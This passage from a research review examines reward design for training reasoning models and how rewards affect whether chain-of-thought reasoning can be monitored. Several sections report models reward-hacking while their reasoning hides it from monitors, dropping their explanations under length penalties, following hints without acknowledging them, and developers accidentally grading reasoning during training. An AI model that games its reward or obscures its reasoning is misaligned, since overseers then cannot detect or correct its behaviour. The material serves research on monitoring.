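Unlike the process rewards for accuracy discussed earlier, these rewards do not check whether a step is correct. A wrong answer with self-contained reasoning earns a total of 1, the same as a correct answer with reasoning that nobody could follow. This did no visible damage to accuracy here, but giving the reasoning reward only when the answer is correct would prevent such ties.

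Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, argue that cutting a text short is a poor test of whether the policy uses it, because the cut also removes information. They keep every line and change the order. If $s$ is the original reasoning and $\tilde{s}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{s}^{(M)}$ are scrambled copies, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer. Suppose $\ell$ is −0.1 with the original order and −0.6 and −0.8 with two scrambled copies. Then $F$ is −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6, so the order of the steps made the answer considerably more likely.

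The CRoS reward is gated, so only correct responses get a bonus. It ranks the correct responses in each group by $F$ and spaces their bonuses evenly from $-\lambda$ for the lowest to $+\lambda$ for the highest. The team trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of ReasoningGym puzzle and tested it on new examples of those puzzles and on five unseen kinds. The team also planted hints and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The sycophancy column averages over four types of hint, and lower is better.

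| Reward | Trained puzzles | Unseen puzzles | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0% | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Outcome only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Outcome and CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 10.7% | 0.191 |
| Outcome and SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 0.106 |
| Outcome and CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

The CIR reward lowered accuracy by two points on the trained puzzles but by more than seven on unseen ones. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues may have seen no loss because they trained and tested on the same kinds of task. The CIR reward also shortened the average chain of thought to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the outcome reward and 1,762 for CRoS. According to the *CRoS* paper, a policy can raise its CIR by including less useful information, so that its answer is less settled wherever the chain of thought is cut off. After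 training with CIR, 31% of the steps were informative, compared with 52% after training with the outcome reward.

The accuracy results for CRoS are less certain than its hint results. CRoS leads SR by three points on the 500 problems from unseen puzzles, but the standard error of that difference is also about three points if we treat the tests as independent.

The model trained with CRoS acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed than the model trained with the outcome reward, but it also followed hints more often. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that follow a hint, the CRoS model followed hints about 22% of the time and left 66% of those cases unacknowledged. Unacknowledged hints therefore affected roughly 14% of all its answers, compared with 11% for the outcome reward. The CRoS model also declined to answer less often on three tests that include unanswerable questions.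 Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that when an answer relies more on the reasoning, it is more susceptible to whatever the reasoning contains.

A frozen copy of the starting model calculates $F$, so the score reflects how the starting model would use the text, which may differ from how the trained policy used it. Reasoning made of independent checks would score low, because scrambling the checks changes little.

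### When a reward on the text is risky

Any reward for reasoning text puts pressure on the text that people hope to use as evidence. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, sort such rewards by how they relate to the output reward. A text reward is aligned if it favours writing down the thinking that earns the output reward, orthogonal if it concerns something unrelated to that thinking, and in conflict if the policy must omit or misdescribe some of that thinking to score well on both.

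In one coin-flip puzzle, the coin starts heads up and the question lists 20 people who each either flip it or leave it alone. The policy has to say which side is up at the end. A reward for recording the coin's state after each person is aligned with the output reward, while a reward for writing in English, like the language reward in DeepSeek-R1, is roughly orthogonal to it.

A length penalty can remove the explanation from a model's reasoning if the model stays accurate enough without it. At first the policy can shorten "the coin now shows heads" to "H", which saves tokens and loses nothing for a reader who knows the notation. Once the text is that compact, the policy can save more tokens only by leaving out some or all of its record of the coin's state. Suppose the full record takes 160 tokens, the penalty is 0.001 per token, and the policy is right 98% of the time when it keeps the record,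 for an average reward of 0.98 − 0.16 = 0.82. If accuracy without the record falls to 60%, the reward is only 0.60 and the policy does better by keeping it. If accuracy falls only to 90%, dropping the record raises the reward to 0.90, and the reader loses the explanation. The length penalties that developers use to cut costs can therefore make reasoning harder to check, especially when a model can do much of the computation without writing it down.

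*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Kaufmann and colleagues as evidence that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. More generally, penalising visible bad reasoning can hide the reasoning without stopping the behaviour.

### A wrong reward on the output alone

A model's reasoning may not stay informative even when the reward ignores it. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks each, rewarding only the output and deliberately using rewards that contradicted the task. They compared these models with controls trained on the correct reward.

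| Task given in the prompt | Wrong reward favoured |
|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Responses over the limit |
| Score two equally good responses | The response from a Gemini model |
| Write a correct program | Programs that pass some tests and fail others |

At the end of training, the models trained with the wrong rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. Their reasoning mostly still described the stated task. In the word-limit task, some outputs were three times too long even though the reasoning mainly discussed staying within the limit. Another language model, which saw the reasoning but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacked responses. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave a monitor nothing to assess.

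A likely explanation is that GRPO, as noted earlier, does not consistently strengthen or weaken a habit that has no effect on the reward. If every response in a group discusses the word limit in the same way, training can change the length of the output without changing that discussion.

These rewards were extreme because they favored nearly the opposite of what the prompt requested. But when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing in it contradicted the reward, average monitorability on that task was slightly lower still. Monitorability can therefore be low without a direct contradiction. The largest model, however, became easier to monitor without the stated limit, because it listed the many topics it was about to cover, which signaled a long response.

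The early gains that Xiong and colleagues found seem at odds with this result because the two tests measure different things. A hint appears in the prompt, so the policy can mention it and a monitor can match the mention to it. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, both sets of models received the same prompts, and the cause of the misbehaviour was in the training history. Better reporting of hints is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch a hack learned in training.

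Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that does not score the reasoning. A language model examined earlier responses and their rewards, inferred what was actually being rewarded, and described it. The researchers then repeated the training with this description in the prompt for half of the responses, but updated the model as if the description had not been there. The model learned to mention in its reasoning what was actually being rewarded, and the monitor flagged 85% of hacked responses instead of 18%. Hacking remained common, at 79%, and the monitor wrongly flagged some control models that had learned the right behaviour.

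### What developers do

OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated this commitment in March 2026 in a post about models' ability to control their own reasoning text. In May, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken this policy by mistake. Graders had access to the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually degrade monitorability.

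The AI safety group Redwood Research, which saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis, mostly agrees with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The evidence rules out a large and easily measured effect, but a grader that penalised only a rare kind of remark could still have taught a model to leave such remarks out without changing the overall monitorability score. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of responses, but frontier training runs are so large that even a small fraction of one may exceed the training in most published experiments.

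Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood's review also warns against focusing only on this error. Rewards on outputs can change the reasoning too, and a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's text may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. Better base models can also do more without writing anything down, as in the coin puzzle when dropping the record reduces accuracy only slightly. OpenAI concludes that monitoring models through their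 chain of thought will become harder as they improve.

### Do the findings conflict?

OpenAI's policy and the successful experiments with text rewards mostly concern different kinds of reward. CIR, SR and CRoS reward reasoning that the answer depends on or that a reader can follow, and none of them penalizes a model for admitting to a hint or a shortcut. OpenAI is mainly worried about graders that reward or penalize what the reasoning reveals, because they give a misbehaving model an incentive to reveal less.

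The most direct evidence that the first kind can help comes from *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), in which Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or any labels of good behaviour. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through training against a monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a reward with a similar aim that uses a monitor. One judge reads only the answer and checks whether an outside influence shaped it, while another reads only the reasoning and checks whether it openly cites that influence. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, such rewards are meant to stay aligned with the output.

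A reward that is neutral about content can still backfire, as the CIR reward did on unseen puzzles. The experiments with CIR, SR and CRoS trained models on puzzles with exact checks, so they do not show what would happen with a faulty output reward. The largest model had 12 billion parameters. These results are a reason to study the rewards further, but they do not show that OpenAI should drop its rule for frontier models.

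Other methods improve explanations without scoring them. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked examples did so in the ReasoningGym experiments, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) keeps the reward the same but changes how the update treats the path from prompt to reasoning to answer. A developer who does reward the text should test it with a measure that isn't part of the reward. For example, the model trained to raise its CIR acknowledged only 10.7% of the hints that changed its answers, fewer than before training.

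## Experiments that can isolate the effect of a reward

To show that a reward caused an improvement, an experiment has to change only the reward and repeat the training often enough to rule out luck. Few published comparisons do both. In Pradipta's thesis, for example, the weights of existing components changed whenever new ones were added. If a developer tunes the learning rate for one reward and reuses it for another, the comparison favors the first. Many comparisons also use a single model family, a test the model may have seen, or a run too short to show where accuracy levels off.

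In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the contradictory advice about reinforcement learning to differences in settings, training data and starting models. In their runs, Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained improved by only about 2%, so a reward tested only on such models could look nearly useless.

### Noise, test settings and token limits

Two training runs with the same reward rarely end at the same accuracy. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs needed with each of two rewards to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ is about

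$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* calculates how many runs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, detecting a five-point difference takes about 16 runs per reward, a three-point difference 44, and a two-point difference 99. Most of the comparisons in earlier sections used one run per reward, or a handful. Reducing the variation between runs lowers the number needed. In one of Verma's set-ups, storing the model at lower precision cut that variation to about a third, and the number of runs needed fell from 56 to about 7.

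*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. It compared an accuracy reward with a faithfulness reward, using three seeds for each, and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness reward scored higher on average, but the third seed alone would have suggested the opposite.

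Test settings can also reverse a result. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when both always output the most likely next token, but 23.6 points lower with thinking mode switched on.

The token limit during testing matters especially for rewards that change length. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from and split each change in pass@1 into three parts:

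- finishing, which means answering before the tokens run out
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in reverse

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. A length penalty could therefore appear to improve reasoning when it only helps the model finish within the limit. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the token limit used in training.

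*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2025)*, a position paper, likewise reports that several well-known gains shrink when the models being compared get the same budget. It recommends checking for contaminated tests and tracking whether models still decline to answer when they should. It leaves experiments on individual reward components to future work.

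### Splitting a gain into three parts

Researchers often estimate the value of a reward by subtracting the accuracy reached with random rewards from the accuracy reached with true ones. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that this difference mixes the effect of making the model's most common answer more likely, which requires no answer key, with the effect of information about which answers are right.

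Gao separates them with four conditions: no training ($a_F$), a random reward ($a_R$), a reward for matching the group's majority answer ($a_M$), and a true reward ($a_T$). The total gain is then

$$a_T - a_F = (a_R - a_F) + (a_M - a_R) + (a_T - a_M)$$

This holds for any four numbers because the intermediate terms cancel. Gao estimated the differences mainly with a simulator in which the prior strength is the probability that the model's most common answer to a problem is correct. The table shows the accuracies calculated from the published differences.

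| Condition | Prior strength 0.20 | Prior strength 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.9% | 76.2% |
| Random reward | 16.6% | 76.0% |
| Majority-vote reward | 9.0% | 87.6% |
| True reward | 35.9% | 88.3% |

For the weak model, replacing majority-vote rewards with true rewards raises accuracy by 26.9 points, which is 139% of the 19.3-point gap between true and random rewards. The figure exceeds 100% because the majority was usually wrong, so rewarding its answer produced accuracy 7.6 points lower than random rewards did. For the strong model, the same replacement adds only 0.7 points, which Gao gives as 5% of the gap. The gap between true and random rewards therefore measures different things in different models and is not comparable across them.

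The simulator's random reward does almost nothing by construction, though, while random rewards have produced large gains in real runs. Applying the same subtraction to Shao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 attributes 21.4 of the 29.1 points gained to the random reward, 5.7 to the majority-vote step and 2.0 to the true-reward step. Their majority answers came from the starting model and stayed fixed, whereas Gao's change during training. Gao's "re-audits" of two published results are also simulator runs, with settings chosen to resemble the original models, not new analyses of the original data.

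The checks on real models are small. In one, Llama-3.2-1B answered 24 grade-school problems six times each. Single attempts were right 35% of the time, and the majority answer was right 46% of the time. A perfect selector, which picked a correct answer whenever one of the six attempts had it, scored 71%. This check involved no training, and a trained policy would not necessarily reach 71% in one attempt.

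Gao also trained two models with GRPO for 80 steps and tested them on 50 problems. The majority-vote step raised accuracy by 4 points for a Qwen model and lowered it by 2 points for a Llama model. Gao takes this as confirmation that whether the step helps or hurts depends on the model's strength. But these are differences of only two problems and one problem. The Llama model, which Gao calls weaker, also started with higher accuracy than the Qwen model, 50% compared with 44%.

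Gao calls the last term "reward design", but it measures the value of having correct answers to check against. It cannot show whether a developer should add a length penalty or score intermediate steps. Testing those choices would require a fifth condition that uses a composite reward. If its accuracy is $a_D$, the relevant difference is $a_D - a_T$.

### Controlling what the model has already seen

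Researchers usually do not know exactly what a model's pretraining data contained, so they cannot tell whether reinforcement learning taught the model something or brought out what it had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; ICML 2026), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated arithmetic stories. A program built each problem from a known chain of operations, so the researchers could set its difficulty and check every step exactly.

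One study pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems too, by up to 42%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can bring out existing abilities or add new ones, depending on the difficulty of the training problems.

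The result still depended on the starting model. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data that consisted of simple two-operation problems set in a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to that kind of story when the share was zero or 0.1%, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

They also divided a fixed compute budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning that continues next-token training on a narrower set of problems. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations. More reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems.

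Finally, the team compared rewards. Mixing step scores into the outcome reward, or rewarding a correct answer only if every step was right, raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But the test also counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which favours rewards based on the steps. The experiment therefore does not show that step rewards produced more correct final answers.

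This approach can establish cause and effect in a small model, but not how large the effect would be in a model trained on web data. The step checks were exact, unlike those of a learned process reward model. The researchers also held the pretraining data fixed when they compared rewards, so they did not measure whether the best reward depends on the starting model.

### Searching for a better reward

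Instead of comparing two or three hand-written rewards, researchers can generate many and test them all. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) used the language model Kimi K2 to write 50 reward functions in five rounds. They added each candidate to three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the answer, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps with the combined reward. After each round, they gave Kimi K2 the rankings of the earlier candidates. The whole search took about 40 hours on one GPU.

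The team ranked rewards by F1, which here combines how often the model's readable answers are right with how often it gives a readable answer. The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. The best candidate counted lines of reasoning and gave the maximum score for three or more. The team also trained with seven ensembles, each the sum of several candidates.

| Rewards added to the three fixed ones | F1 | Accuracy, strict format | Accuracy, any format |
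|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% | – |
| Best single candidate | 0.787 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 0.738 | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| One from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% | 67.3% |

Adding one explicit reward component raised strict accuracy by 21 points, but part of that gain may only be better formatting. The top-three ensemble was well behind the best ensemble under strict scoring, but level with it when the evaluation accepted answers in any format. The paper's table of any-format scores omits the run with no added rewards, so the size of the improvement in reasoning is unknown.

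The selection was also biased, because the team ranked candidates on the same GSM8K test questions it used to report the final results. With 50 candidates, some will score well partly by luck. But three runs of the best ensemble gave similar results, with an average F1 of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.013, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap between that ensemble and the fixed rewards. Luck could easily explain the order among the five best ensembles, which the paper's tests do not distinguish.

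Ahmadi and colleagues credit the ranked feedback, because an ensemble of five randomly chosen candidates scored an F1 of only 0.047. But that ensemble included the worst candidate, which had scored 0.059 by itself. A fair control would draw many random ensembles, or repeat the search without showing Kimi K2 the rankings.

The worst candidate reward gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and fewer points for a correct answer with longer reasoning. The policy learned to write almost no reasoning and guess, even though the bonus required a correct answer. Another candidate deducted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The policy learned to avoid writing the right number in its reasoning and then guessed. A search like this can find promising rewards and expose bad ones with little compute, but 500 steps on one small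 model cannot show which reward would work best in a long run.

### Comparing ceilings as well as scores

A reward can speed up learning without changing the accuracy the policy eventually reaches. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two by fitting a curve to accuracy over the course of training:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

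Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises.

Their runs with different limits on response length show why this matters. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling was 61.0% and the halfway point was at 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the ceiling was higher, at 64.5%, but the halfway point was at 11,272 GPU-hours. The next table uses these fits and assumes that both runs started at 30%.

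| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A researcher who stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours and compared only the scores would choose the set-up with the lower ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours but compared only one reward component, a length penalty. The fitted ceiling stayed about the same when this penalty replaced their usual length control, which interrupts long reasoning and asks for an answer. They did not test training without any length control, and they left structured and dense rewards to future work. No study in this report compares composite rewards by their fitted ceilings.

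Such a comparison would have to be precise. In their experiments, three repeat runs of the same recipe suggested an error margin of two points on the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one set-up, so a software difference between two teams could easily outweigh the effect of their rewards. A fitted curve can also miss reward hacking that begins after the period used for the fit.

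### Switching components on and off

Researchers usually test a composite reward by removing one component at a time. This can hide the value of components that have the same effect. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither of two components and 60% with either one or both. Removing one from the full reward leaves accuracy at 60%, so each looks useless, although having at least one raises accuracy by ten percentage points.

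A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination. In a small example, NVIDIA's GDPO experiment described earlier, gating the length reward raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and by 4.6 points with GDPO. The difference of 1.5 points is the interaction, or how much the effect of one choice depends on the other. In a factorial experiment in Gao's simulator, the interaction between reward and prior strength was almost as large as the average effect of the reward (−0.089 compared with +0.091).

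*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization (2026)* comes close to a full factorial experiment. It compares models trained with a reward for getting the basic elements of an answer right, a reward for combining them correctly, or both. Using both rewards gave the highest accuracy.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic (2026)* removed one reward component at a time, and its results show that a component's measured effect can also depend on the metric. On a task of finding evidence in arguments, removing the attribution component raised accuracy from 71.0% to 99.5% but lowered F1 from 43.2 to 33.3.

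Training time is the main obstacle to larger experiments. *ReFIne (2025)* uses a reward with four equally weighted terms, and each training run takes about two days. Testing all 15 combinations with at least one term would take about a month of consecutive runs. *ReFIne* instead removed two of the terms, one at a time, and only on its smallest model.

### A decisive experiment

An experiment could settle much of the dispute by rewarding correct answers in every run and switching step scores, a length penalty and a reward for readable reasoning on and off, which gives eight combinations. Researchers would test each combination with the weighted sum normalised, as in GRPO, and with each component normalised separately, as in GDPO. With three model families and two sizes of each, the design needs 8 × 2 × 6 = 96 runs.

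Each component would be on in 48 runs and off in 48. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, the design could detect an average effect of about 2.9 points and an interaction between two components of about 5.7 points. Within one model, each component would be on in only eight runs and off in eight, so the smallest detectable effect would be seven points. That would fall to 2.4 points if the standard deviation were only 1.7 points, as it was for accuracy in Ahmadi and colleagues' three repeat runs. The accuracy-only reward needs extra runs because the case for simple rewards depends on that condition.

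| Problem in earlier comparisons | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Settings tuned for one reward | The same number of tuning trials for every reward, scored on separate questions |
| Gains that any reward would bring | Random and majority-vote rewards on every model |
| Contaminated tests | At least 1,000 questions written or generated after the models' training data was collected |
| Short training | Long runs, compared by fitted ceiling and speed |
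| Token limits that favour short answers | Tests at several limits, including one above the training limit |
| Accuracy as the only measure | Tokens per answer, and whether readers can follow and check the reasoning |

Experiments should include at least one model family with public training data, so that researchers can search that data for the test questions. They should also include an earlier and a later pretraining checkpoint of one model, because models from different families differ in far more than their level of knowledge.

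At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the 96 runs would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, nearly four times the total that Khatri and colleagues used. Running each for only 4,000 GPU-hours at first would take about 384,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could then continue the runs for the rewards with the highest fitted ceilings and for the accuracy-only reward. Choosing by current accuracy would favour rewards under which accuracy rises quickly but levels off early.

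If some composite reward reached a clearly higher accuracy ceiling in most of the families, that would be strong evidence against the view that a reward should check only the answer. If models trained with a composite reward only matched the accuracy of those trained with the accuracy-only reward but used far fewer tokens, the claim about accuracy would still hold, but the result would count against using the simple reward in a product where cost matters.

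The case for explicit rewards would be weakest if the accuracy-only reward did as well as every composite reward on accuracy, compute and readability. It would also be much weaker if composAites did better early in training but levelled off at the same performance or lower, or if readability improved only on the measure used in the reward.

The claim that the starting model matters more than the reward would be weaker if changing the reward altered the gain from training more than changing the model did. This test needs a realistic range of models, because including a very weak one would make the starting model look decisive. The claim would also be weaker if trained models reliably solved new problems that their starting models failed in hundreds of attempts. Existing evidence suggests that they don't. In Yang's comparison, reach added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems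 that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still qualified after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. But those models had trained mainly on mathematics and started from models that already reasoned at length.

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference must be to count as an effect. For the accuracy ceiling, two points would be a reasonable minimum, since that is the margin of error Khatri and colleagues found between identical runs. Cost and readability have no such natural threshold, so the minimum depends on what the model is for.
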